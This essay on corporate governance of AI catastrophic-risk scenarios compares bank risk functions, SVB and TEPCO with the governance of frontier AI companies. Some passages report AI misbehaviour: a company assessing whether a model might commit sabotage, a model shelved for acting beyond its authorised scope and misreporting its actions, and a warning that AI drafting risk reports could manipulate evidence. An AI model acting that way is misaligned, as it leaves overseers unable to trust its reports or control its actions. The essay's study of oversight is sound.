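The clearest statement of these incentives comes from banking. In *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, a speech he gave as the Bank of England's head of financial stability, Haldane (2009) recalled a seminar from a few years before the financial crisis. Officials had found that banks used very modest shocks in their stress tests, and asked why. One banker explained that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test and show it to management, because in a shock that bad, staff would very likely lose their bonuses and possibly their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway.

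This is one remark at one meeting, reported years later by someone who thought events had proved it right. Still, the banker was speaking against his own industry's interest in front of its regulators, and nobody seems to have contradicted him. The second half of his explanation applies to AI companies with a small change. They have no tradition of government rescues, but their shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. In the invented example, $4.5 trillion of the damage falls on other people whether or not a government steps in.

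Haldane distinguished this explanation from what he called disaster myopia, the habit of underestimating dangers that haven't struck for a long time. British regulators required banks to simulate a once-in-25-years shock. As of 2007, the worst annual fall in GDP in the previous 25 years was 1.4%, while the average one-in-25-year fall in records going back to 1857 was 3.8%. An analyst with no bonus at stake could have looked at recent data and simulated the milder recession. Haldane suspected that the authorities had made the same mistake in the tests they required.

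Haldane also reported that when officials later asked banks to test a recession much like the one then under way, some replied that they ran such exercises once a year and that a new one would take months. He concluded that the banks had been using stress tests to satisfy their regulators rather than to manage risk in any meaningful way.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, the day after customers withdrew more than $40bn. It had put their deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, reported in a review that April that the bank had broken its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the bank dealt with a breach by changing its model to assume that customers would leave their deposits in the bank for longer.

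The change greatly reduced the bank's modeled risk, although it held the same bonds as before. According to The Washington Post (2023), which drew on the bank's securities filings, a measure of future cash flows fell by more than 27% under the old model if rates rose by two points, but by less than 5% under the new one. The bank supported the new assumption with a consultant's study and its own analysis, but the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the review, judged that support to be poor.

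The bank did something similar with its liquidity stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could pay out enough cash in a crisis. At the end of August 2022 its test showed a shortfall of roughly $18bn over 30 days. In October managers changed two sets of assumptions, which lowered the bank's modelled needs by about $8bn and $5bn. The Federal Reserve also criticised other practices that closely match the other ways of softening a scenario.

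| Way of softening | What Silicon Valley Bank did |
|---|---|
| Leaving a scenario out | Its board-level limit on interest-rate risk tested only a gradual fall in rates |
| Narrowing it | It assumed that many withdrawals would come after day 30, outside the 30-day test |
| Lowering severity | Its main liquidity scenario unfolded over time, with no sudden shock |
| Discounting likelihood | It assumed that customers were less likely to move their deposits |
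| Assuming safeguards work | It counted on emergency funding that it had not properly tested |
| Moving a threshold | It called its 30-day shortfall "operational", which made a breach of the rules sound like a technicality |
| Finishing too late | Managers did not properly highlight the liquidity problems to the full board until November 2022 |

The table lists the bank's actions and their effects, but not its motives. The Federal Reserve could not tell from the bank's records or interviews with supervisors why managers made the October changes. It noted that the changes were much less conservative and coincided with severe shortfalls. Senior managers' incentives favored such changes, since their pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns and took no account of risk. A former employee involved in risk management told The Washington Post that there was pressure every quarter to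 deliver earnings.

The case is weaker evidence against first-line ownership than it first appears, because the bank also had a separate financial risk group, which tended to collaborate with the business when it should have challenged it. Supervisors, too, accepted the label "operational". So a company could move its scenario analysis out of the first line and still repeat most of what the table describes.

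### TEPCO's tsunami estimate

In 2008, a unit of Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) produced a severe scenario for the company's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the unit estimated the plant could be struck by a tsunami higher than part of the ground it stood on. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the plant and disabled its emergency generators.

The events in between have been litigated at length. CNIC, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, followed the criminal trial of three executives. By its account, the defendants delayed and rejected protective measures that employees had requested and an executive committee had approved. If that account is right, the people closest to the plant did their job but had no power to make anyone act on the result.

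The courts were less sure that the executives had done wrong. The trial court acquitted them in 2019, doubting the reliability of the government earthquake assessment on which the warnings rested. Japan's Supreme Court later finalized the acquittal of the two surviving executives and, according to Newsday, held that a tsunami of that size had been unforeseeable. In a separate shareholder suit, a Tokyo court found the same assessment "scientifically credible" in 2022 (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*) and ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about ¥13.3 trillion. A higher court overturned that award in June 2025, and one plaintiff was determined to appeal to the Supreme Court (Arab News Japan, 2025).

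It is also uncertain whether acting on the estimate would have saved the plant. In another judgment, the Supreme Court of Japan described the estimate as reasonable and said it allowed for the worst case then imaginable. But the estimate was for a magnitude 8.2 earthquake and flooding of up to about 2.6 metres near the buildings. The actual earthquake was magnitude 9.1, and the water there reached about 5.5 metres.

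So TEPCO is a better example of delay than of a softened estimate. The judges had years to think about it and still couldn't agree on whether the science behind the warning was solid enough to act on. An executive facing a scenario that would be expensive to prepare for can nearly always find the same doubt and ask for more research in good faith.

### Pressure from what a finding would trigger

Direct evidence from AI companies is scarce, so Karnofsky's account of Anthropic is unusually useful. The company's old policy required specified safeguards for any model that crossed a specified capability level, and the company implied that it would pause if it couldn't provide them. The next levels concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the automation of AI research. People generally understood these levels to require protecting model weights against state-backed attackers.

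The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protections ready by then without a pause that might last years, or restrictions that would amount to one. He also believed a pause by Anthropic alone would do little for the public, because competitors would carry on.

In these conditions, he writes, the company's risk assessment felt "subject to distortive pressures". He describes enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he is hardly a neutral judge, and motivated reasoning would have seemed reasonable to him too.

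Karnofsky advised on the policy and reported to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with it. He still faced the pressure even though he wasn't running a product team, because it came from what a finding would trigger as well as from the position of the person writing it. The company in the invented example has the same conflict, and any other employee doing the job would have faced it too.

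His account also adds a public-spirited motive that the example leaves out. Someone who sincerely believes that a rule will do harm may soften a scenario with a clear conscience to avoid triggering the rule, and cutting their bonus or taking away their shares would make no difference.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund agree that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. If the company had kept its pledge and relied on the policy's escape clause, which let it relax its safeguards when competitors had weaker ones, they think it would instead have had an incentive to understate how much the model added to existing risk.

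### Anthropic's remedy and its critics

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. The company now publishes risk reports every three to six months that describe the level of risk and explain why it is going ahead. Karnofsky argues that people writing such reports find it easier to be honest when a bad conclusion doesn't trigger consequences they think are unreasonable.

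A critic commented on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic had got rid of the pressure simply by removing the consequences. The critic argued that the tension between safety and commercial success would keep growing as models improved, and that the company was now free to release very unsafe ones. If fear of a pause could distort the company's judgement, the critic added, there was reason to doubt it could govern itself at all. Karnofsky answered that he had meant psychological pressure, which executives hadn't imposed. He said people also feel pressure not to admit mistakes, and nobody treats that as a failure of governance.

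Karnofsky's answer clears the executives of pressuring the assessors, but the assessments could still be biased, since motivated reasoning doesn't require instructions from executives. The critic's point about authority is also hard to refute. Assessors can easily be honest about a scenario that triggers no action, but the company can ignore it just as easily. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic has made its assessments more candid by giving severe findings less power than they used to have.

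Anthropic has signed the EU Code, so if an author on its risk team concludes that a model's risks aren't acceptable, the company still has a serious problem.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the new policy but came round to it, because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. But they object that Anthropic will still be "grading its own homework", because it largely reports on itself and the policy requires independent review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances. They also found that version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations without explanation, which makes the changes hard for any outsider to interpret. They guess that the company now thinks these risks are unlikely to lead to a catastrophe.

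The new version also dropped a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Once a model reached that threshold, the old policy required the company to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The remaining threshold applies to models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

These changes look like leaving scenarios out and moving a threshold, but they might equally reflect better evidence about which risks matter. Williams and Freund don't accuse Anthropic of softening anything. Anthropic didn't give the reasons that would have shown which it was. A reader of the grid scenario would want to know, since an attack on a power grid is a cyber operation.

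A finding can have consequences without halting the company. Karnofsky concludes that targets push a company hardest when they are ambitious and achievable. A severe scenario could require the team responsible for the weak safeguard to respond within a month, or delay one feature until that team responds. In the invented example, a consequence that cost the company $100m and achieved half the safety benefit would protect $250m of its value, so the company would have its own reason to want the finding.

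### Which jobs these teams should keep

Product and research teams should continue to supply technical facts, including ones the scenario writer hasn't asked about, such as a forgotten backup or the tools planned for the next model. They also remain responsible for repairing the safeguards that a scenario shows to be weak.

Product and research teams should help write catastrophic scenarios but not control them. An engineer can propose scenarios, sit with the writer and correct mistakes, but somebody outside the team should decide what stays in. If an engineer wants to remove insiders from the stolen-weights scenario, the company should record the request and the reason.

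The researchers who trained a model to refuse harmful requests should estimate how quickly thieves could remove that training from a stolen copy. They should write the estimate down before they learn what result would delay the launch. The company shouldn't rely on that estimate alone, because the researchers are judging their own work. Someone else should combine it with the estimates for the other steps in the scenario and be accountable for the final number.

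First-line staff can usefully challenge scenarios about other teams' safeguards. A model researcher may see a flaw in the security team's reasoning that a risk officer would miss. But the two teams probably share a launch date, so first-line staff shouldn't be the only challengers. They also shouldn't review scenarios about their own safeguards.

Any of these teams should be able to commission a scenario, but none should be able to refuse or cancel one. People outside these teams should approve and audit scenarios. The executives who run research and product may still decide whether to release the model, but they should have to consider the unedited scenario first. If they think it is wrong, they can attach a signed note saying so.

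## A second-line risk function as owner

If product and research teams shouldn't control the scenarios, the usual alternative is a second-line risk function. Its staff work inside the company, so they can ask about forgotten backups, but they have no product to launch. They could write the stolen-weights scenario, collect estimates from the engineers who know each step, and be accountable for the final estimate, though someone else would still have to challenge the result.

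Banks have relied on risk functions for decades, and some of those functions failed badly in the 2008 financial crisis. How useful a risk function is depends in large part on arrangements that an organisation chart doesn't show.

### What makes a risk function independent

The risk head's reporting line matters because everyone a scenario passes through can edit it. A risk head who reports to the head of research has to get the scenario past someone whose launch it threatens. Reporting to the chief executive is better, but the chief executive usually wants the launch too. The Federal Reserve requires the chief risk officers of large US banks to report both to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. The chief executive can then dispute a finding but can't easily keep it from the board.

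Tying risk staff's bonuses to launches or revenue would undo much of the benefit of moving the work to them. Company shares are harder to avoid, since AI companies pay so many of their staff partly in shares, but a board could pay risk staff more in cash. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) make the board or its risk committee responsible for approving the chief risk officer's pay and budget.

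The risk function's budget has to include computing power. Testing how well a model can attack control systems once someone has removed its refusals takes processors that the research teams also want. If the risk function has to borrow them, a research lead can block the analysis of a scenario by withholding processors, without ever disagreeing with the scenario itself.

The Basel principles also require the board or its risk committee to approve the dismissal of a chief risk officer, and the bank to disclose the departure publicly. These rules protect against an open dismissal, but executives can still weaken a risk function more quietly by folding the team into another department or leaving the top job empty. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for roughly eight months of 2022, the year its managers changed the assumptions in their models.

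An AI company's risk head has to be able to go to the board without an invitation. Under the Basel principles, outside directors should be able to meet the chief risk officer without other executives present. The AI company's risk head needs the same opportunity, and should be able to put a scenario on the board's agenda even when the chief executive would prefer to wait.

The risk function needs a standing right to see models, logs and plans. For the stolen-weights scenario, it would need to test the model with its refusals removed, read the records of who has copied the weights, and know which customers are about to get exemptions from the filters. If it has to request each log separately, the people who keep the logs learn what it suspects and can take three weeks to reply. Security staff will reasonably object to giving a whole department this access, so the company might clear only two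 or three people for the most sensitive material.

A risk team that sees the plans six months ahead can also write the scenario before anyone has promised a launch date, when people have much less to lose from a severe answer. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that developers can do most risk modelling before the final training run, because it doesn't require the finished model. Capability measurements and open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed, have to wait.

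### Getting enough technical knowledge

These protections won't help a risk officer who can't tell whether an engineer is right. The company could hire specialists who have trained large models or broken into well-defended networks, but they are expensive and their knowledge goes out of date quickly. Someone who stopped training models two years ago may be wrong about how hard it is to remove a model's refusals today.

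Rotating researchers through the risk function, for perhaps a year each, keeps its knowledge fresher, and the researchers take some of the risk team's habits back to their own teams. But a researcher who expects to return to the same manager has a reason not to embarrass that manager. The company can reduce this problem by having the risk head write the researcher's performance review and by offering the researcher a place on a different team afterwards.

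The company can also place risk staff among the engineers. *Managing Risks*, by Robert Kaplan and Anette Mikes (2012), describes this arrangement at JP Morgan Private Bank, where risk managers worked alongside the people running investment portfolios and reported both to line executives and to a central risk function. While a decision was still open, they could ask what would happen if an assumption failed. Kaplan and Mikes warn that embedded risk managers may "go native" and start helping to make deals they should be questioning.

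Their best-known example is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds robotic spacecraft. JPL uses a risk review board of independent technical experts to challenge each project's engineers on their designs and risk assessments. The full board meets only once or twice a year, and its head meets the project leader every quarter. One board member describes the participants as tearing each other apart in the meetings, and the engineers have to think in advance about how to defend each decision.

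The JPL board also controls reserves of money and time. A part that modestly extends an earlier mission might need a reserve of 10% to 20% of its budget, while one that has never worked before might need 50% to 75%. JPL has postponed or cancelled projects that couldn't fund the reserves.

An AI company could copy this. Suppose a team plans to launch a model in 20 weeks, and the stolen-weights scenario reveals an alarm that will take six weeks to fix. The team will miss its date if its reserve is 15%, or three weeks, but not if it is 50%, or ten weeks. The larger reserve gives the team less reason to soften the scenario, because accepting it won't delay the launch. The risk function has to set the reserve before it knows what the scenario will show, or the team will bargain over the reserve and the scenario at the same time.

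JPL's schedule would suit an AI company less well. Kaplan and Mikes explain that the board can meet rarely because the laws of nature behind its risks don't change, and they prefer closer contact where risks change quickly, as in banking. An AI company's models and its attackers both change within months. JPL's engineers also suffer directly when a spacecraft fails, so they and the reviewers want much the same thing, whereas most of the damage from a power-grid attack would fall on people outside the AI company. The account describes only one admired organisation, so it can't show how the same projects would have gone without the board.

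People can easily underestimate how much asking this work involves. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes a six-month effort at Anthropic to assess the risk of sabotage by one of its own models. The team spent most of the last several months gathering information from hundreds of people, such as who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how fast anyone would respond. The team also found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered for two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe in its report.

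A short-staffed risk team may want the company's own models to draft scenarios, but according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), very advanced AI systems that do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment might also be able to manipulate the evidence.

### Evidence from banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether stronger risk functions go with smaller losses at large US bank holding companies. They built an index of the risk function's strength and independence at each company. The index covered whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

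Companies with a higher score before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured as the average return on a company's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about twelve days. From 1995 to 2010, companies with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

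*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) looks more closely at the reporting line by comparing US banks' share returns and returns on equity during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks did significantly better if their chief risk officer reported directly to the board rather than to the chief executive. Standard measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly showed no significant relationship with performance, and some showed a negative one.

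These are correlations, and they could appear even if risk functions had no effect. Imagine 100 banks, half with cautious managers and half with bold ones. In a crisis the cautious banks lose 5% of their value and the bold ones lose 15%, regardless of their risk functions. Cautious managers tend to like strong risk functions, so 40 of the 50 cautious banks have one, but only 10 of the 50 bold banks do. The banks with strong risk functions then lose 7% on average and the others lose 13%, entirely because of the difference in managers.

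Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by using the previous year's score and comparing each company with itself over time, so a company's long-standing caution couldn't explain the result. But a new chief executive who promoted the risk officer and cut risky lending in the same year still could. Aebi and colleagues had only one crisis to study, and a board that has its risk officer report directly to it probably watches risk more closely in other ways too.

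Some evidence points the other way. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, found that large US banks that appointed chief risk officers later held more of the new and riskier kinds of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets). They suggest that the new officers saw their job as raising returns for a given level of risk, and that trading managers relaxed because someone else was now policing them.

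The findings are compatible, because a bank can appoint a risk officer without giving them any power. Ellul and Yerramilli's index scores banks higher for the risk officer's pay and seniority, while Pernell and colleagues studied what happened after banks appointed one. Together, the studies moderately support the view that a risk officer's standing and reporting line matter, and they give a company little reason to think that creating the post is enough.

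The bank studies are less informative about catastrophes that mostly hurt outsiders, because both of the favourable ones measured banks' success largely by profits and share prices. A risk officer who protects shareholders well might still accept a scenario in which the company survives but a region loses power for two weeks.

### How risk functions fail

After the financial crisis and a scandal over rigged interest rates, the UK Parliament set up a Commission on Banking Standards. In its final report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), the Commission criticised how banks had used the three lines model, which it thought had "promoted a wholly misplaced sense of security". Banks had blurred responsibilities, and staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge the people making money. In much of the work, staff followed a process without exercising judgement.

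An AI company could easily end up in the same place. The risk function sends 40 comments on the stolen-weights scenario, the engineers mark each one "addressed", and the estimated probability of theft stays at 2%, even though everyone has followed the procedure. JPL's arrangement partly solves this, because engineers take comments more seriously when the person making them controls part of the schedule. The company could also require the engineers to answer the two or three most important objections in writing and send those answers to whoever approves the scenario.

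Engineers may also stop feeling responsible for danger once a separate team owns it, which is roughly what Pernell and colleagues think happened to traders. This is a good reason to leave the first line in charge of its own safeguards. Campos and colleagues want each risk to have a named owner who is personally responsible for managing it. In the grid example, the head of security could own the risk of theft and have to fix the alarm, while the risk function owned the scenario that tested the alarm. The arrangement fails if the head of security can meet that responsibility by persuading the risk function to write a milder scenario.

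The most serious objection is that executives will capture the risk function or overrule it. HBOS, a large British bank, came close to collapse in 2008 and needed a takeover and public money. In *An accident waiting to happen* (2013), the same parliamentary commission identified the bank's risk function as a major weakness. The group risk directors lacked experience of running a risk function, and real power lay with the lending divisions. The directors also knew that their best hopes of promotion were elsewhere in the bank, which gave them a reason to push less hard even if nobody threatened them.

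Paul Moore, who had run HBOS's regulatory risk team, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that the bank had dismissed him after he warned that it was growing too fast. HBOS rejected this, citing an investigation by KPMG, which was also its auditor. The commission's findings don't depend on Moore being right, since a risk director who has no experience and hopes for a job in lending is weak whether or not the bank punishes dissent.

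To strengthen control functions, the commission wanted banks to need their outside directors' agreement before dismissing or punishing the head of one, and a named director to be personally responsible for protecting the function's independence. This addresses the pressure Moore described. It would do less to keep a risk director independent if they hope for promotion, so an AI company should also avoid treating the job as a step toward running a product.

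No arrangement can guarantee that the risk function always gets its way, and none should. Someone has to weigh a 1 in 220 chance of a blackout against the benefits of releasing the model, and a team that considers only risk is poorly suited to do that. A strong risk function can still make sure that executives who overrule a scenario do so openly and that the board sees the original version.

### What AI companies have published

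In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The results suggest that most of them have hardly begun to build a second line. The median score for risk governance was 20%, with Anthropic highest at 49% and Cohere lowest at 7%. SaferAI found that no company had an established central function to coordinate all its risk management.

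| What SaferAI looked for | Best score | The rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Eight companies scored 0%, and so did the median |
| A central risk function | NVIDIA, 50% | Nine companies scored 0% |
| A group that advises management on risk decisions | OpenAI, 90% | Meta and Naver came next, with 25% |
| People who can challenge management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | Seven companies scored 10% or below |

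NVIDIA got half marks for a central function because its framework mentions risk management teams with the authority and expertise to intervene but doesn't spell out their roles. Amazon's framework shows why those roles matter. If a model crosses a critical threshold, the team that ran the tests reports to senior leaders, including the senior vice president responsible for developing the model, who needs to know but also has the most to lose from a delay.

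SaferAI scored only what the frameworks contain, so a score can be higher or lower than the company's actual risk function deserves. The criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, most of whom also work at SaferAI, and they reward companies for resembling established high-risk industries. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came second on governance with 38%. The reviewers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score.

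At least two of the 12 companies have since changed their documents. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, replacing the one SaferAI scored, and has revised it several times. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the new laws in California and the EU, but it kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

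### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic scored high for having a risk officer because of its Responsible Scaling Officer, though the reviewers couldn't tell whether the post belonged to the first line or the second. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July describes the job more fully, and most of it looks like first-line work.

Under that policy, Anthropic's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the risk report. The company then collects internal feedback on weaknesses in the method and gaps in the evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report and the feedback, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about developing and deploying the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance, usually hear about the decision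 afterwards.

Someone who approves deployments is making business decisions, even if they are involved for safety reasons. The officer also oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources. Other duties are closer to the second line, such as checking major contracts against the policy and investigating reports that staff have broken it. The officer is best described as a senior executive with a veto and some compliance duties. That role has far more authority than most risk officers have, but it leaves the job of independent challenger unfilled.

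The drawback of this combination is that the same two people approve both the risk assessment and the release. The policy's governance section also doesn't cover who sets the officer's pay, who can dismiss them, or whether they may run research at the same time. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He took over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was chief technology officer. Few people could match their technical knowledge or standing in the company, but either would have found it hard to see the company's research as an outsider does.

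The officer also interprets the policy and can propose changes to it. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of such changes. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, the company amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The earlier wording had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. The change may well have been a sensible correction to an unrealistic target, but it also narrowed the standard just before the company had to meet it. An independent risk function could have recorded whether it agreed with the change.

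The current policy has reduced one conflict of interest by letting staff report suspected violations of the policy to people other than the officer, including at least one executive who doesn't work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member can receive it.

### Anthropic's internal stress-testing team

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team resembles a second line. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's researchers assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might take harmful actions of its own accord that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible. The stress-testing team, which was separate from those researchers, reviewed their work, as did METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

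The stress-testing team had access that most risk functions lack. According to Bowman, it saw all the information the authors had, checked their facts, analyzed many of the results itself and wrote a critique. The reviewers agreed with the overall level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Anthropic published their review beside the report, and the authors acknowledged that they still disagreed with some of it. After drafting the report and working with the two review teams, the authors also substantially changed their threat models, which are accounts of the specific ways a model could cause harm.

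This is good evidence that an internal team can get deep access and criticise colleagues in public, but weaker evidence that the team could stop anything. Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and the report followed in late October, so the review could not have delayed the launch. Anthropic (2025) also determined that the model hadn't crossed the threshold at which its policy would have required such a report. A harsh verdict therefore wouldn't have triggered a pause, and the reviewers faced little of the pressure Karnofsky described. They also worked through several rounds of revision with the authors, so they were partly judging a document they had helped to shape.

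The team has kept its role in later assessments. METR (2026) received a draft of the team's review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also gave the team the passages it had removed from the public version of a 2026 report on a newer model, Mythos Preview. In that report, Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for previous models. The July policy requires internal feedback on every risk report but does not give this or any other team a permanent right to provide it. Anthropic could strengthen its second line with little effort by writing the team into the policy and letting its head take disagreements to the board.

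### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI, by contrast, placed its head of preparedness inside its Safety Systems organisation, working with the research, policy and product teams, according to a job advertisement reported by SiliconANGLE (2025). The duties included developing threat models, running capability evaluations and setting risk thresholds. Whoever holds the post can therefore influence the scenario, the evidence about the model and the level at which the company has to act, so a separate reviewer matters a great deal.

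At OpenAI, the reviewer is the Safety Advisory Group, which the *Preparedness Framework* describes as an internal, cross-functional group of company leaders. It examines reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. SaferAI gave the group 90% as an advisory body but only 50% for challenging leadership, partly because leadership can make decisions without it. Drawing members from across the company brings in useful knowledge, but some members may run the teams whose launches they are discussing, so the group is only as independent as its members.

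OpenAI has shown it will accept delays. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced in August that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a coming model. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. This is encouraging for anyone writing the stolen-weights scenario, because OpenAI acted before it had proof of the danger.

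In September OpenAI shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, explained the results publicly.

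Few public cases show so clearly that safety findings can make a frontier AI company give up a launch. But staff could point to two tests on which the new model had done worse than the old one, and OpenAI could fall back on the old one. Analysis of a catastrophic scenario rarely produces such definite evidence. In the grid attack scenario, for example, no test could have settled which of the two honest analysts was right about the grid operator.

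OpenAI has also made some checks automatic. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company starts using it internally. A rule like this protects junior staff, who don't have to confront an executive to stop a model that fails. It works only for dangers that somebody has turned into a test, so a company still needs people with the standing to argue about the rest.

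### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind scored 12% for governance, below the median, though it has more internal governance bodies than one would expect from that score. The company has described a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-led by its chief operating officer and its vice president of responsibility, which reviews projects against Google's AI principles. An AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder and chief AGI scientist Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from very powerful systems. Under the February 2025 version of the company's safety framework, these councils or a Google-wide compliance council could review and approve the response plan for a model nearing a dangerous level of capability.

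The score is low partly because SaferAI chose to ignore anything outside the frameworks. The framework earned 10% on one criterion, oversight beyond the board, for referring to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without making clear whether they advise or decide. An outsider would most want to know which of these roles they have in scenario analysis.

The councils appear to be committees of senior people with other jobs, so they are better suited to approving scenarios than writing them. Legg's council probably has the technical knowledge to spot a weak estimate. But a committee that meets occasionally can't spend weeks finding out who would notice if someone stole a copy of the weights, so it depends on whoever prepares its papers. If research teams prepare them, the councils may never see a scenario in which an employee steals the weights.

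## What internal audit can and cannot own

Internal audit exists to tell a committee how far it can trust the papers it receives from others. The board authorises the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit, usually called the chief audit executive, and no other team inside a company is formally as independent. Giving internal audit the scenarios could therefore keep them from anyone with a launch date to meet, but a rule about auditors reviewing their own work is an obstacle.

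### The self-review rule

The profession's current rulebook is the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). Under Standard 2.2, auditors must not assess specific activities for which they used to be responsible. If an auditor gives assurance (an evidence-backed conclusion about whether a process works) on something they were responsible for in the previous 12 months, the Standards presume that their objectivity is impaired.

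If two auditors write the stolen-weights scenario in March, neither can give assurance on it until the following March. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), major model releases come about every 110 days, so about three would happen in that time.

A large audit team could have some auditors write the scenarios and others audit them. But in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) suggests that most developers start with two full-time auditors and a head, and put at least two people on each audit. If two of those three wrote the scenarios, only one would be left to audit them. A larger team doesn't help if the head of audit is responsible for the scenarios, because someone outside the audit function then has to oversee any audit of them.

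The Institute of Internal Auditors does allow some exceptions:

- Auditors may advise on an activity and audit it later, if the head of audit confirms that the advice doesn't impair objectivity and staffs the audit accordingly.
- The head of audit may hold a permanent second role, such as running scenario analysis, if the audit charter documents it and the company gets its assurance elsewhere, for example from an outside firm that reports to the board.
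- If the second role is temporary, an independent third party has to provide the assurance during it and for 12 months afterwards, and the head of audit needs a plan for handing the work back to management.
- When an impairment is unavoidable, the auditors must disclose it. They can then change the staffing, scope or timing of the audit, or outsource it.

The exception for advice is the most useful one here. An auditor can tell the scenario's writers that every figure needs a source and a date, or that they left out employees, but drafting the missing employee scenario would make the auditor one of the writers.

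A company of forty people might reasonably use the exception for a second role, since it may have nobody else to run the analysis, but it then has to buy its audit from outside. This is a bad choice for a larger company, where several other teams could write the scenarios but only internal audit is set up to audit them.

### Auditing a scenario, step by step

The auditors start by listing the harms that the safety framework and the EU Code oblige the company to consider, and checking that each has a dated scenario.

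Auditors also need their own list, in case the company's is incomplete. When planning an audit, they can map the routes by which a risk could occur, break each route into steps and mark the controls along it, as Gomez and colleagues describe. This is close to scenario analysis, but its purpose is to decide what to inspect. If the auditors' map includes theft by an employee and the company's scenarios don't, the auditors have found a gap. The map should stay a planning tool, because if the risk team copies it into the official scenario, the auditors will be reviewing their own work next year.

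Next they trace each likelihood and severity figure to its evidence. The 10% chance of theft might come from a recent test of the company's defences, or from one engineer's opinion in a chat message. Schuett suggests that auditors redo the calculation themselves and run experiments, such as asking an engineer to break a policy to see whether anyone notices. In the stolen-weights scenario, an engineer could try five times to copy a dummy file as large as the weights. If the alarm catches nine thefts in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance of it missing three or more is less than 1%. Three misses would therefore be enough to reject the nine-in-ten assumption, but not to provide a better figure.

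The auditors then compare the drafts with the approved version. For each change to a figure or a definition, they record who made it, when, and what new evidence there was. They need the company's drafts to do this, and their first finding may be that the company did not keep them.

The drafts also show who disagreed, and the auditors should interview those people, including any who have since moved to other projects. One sample test in Gomez and colleagues checks unredacted board and committee minutes for any model the company deployed despite unresolved safety concerns or dissent. Interviews can reveal objections missing from the minutes. Schuett would also have auditors receive whistleblowers' reports, so that whistleblowers can raise concerns with someone independent of management without sending secrets outside the company.

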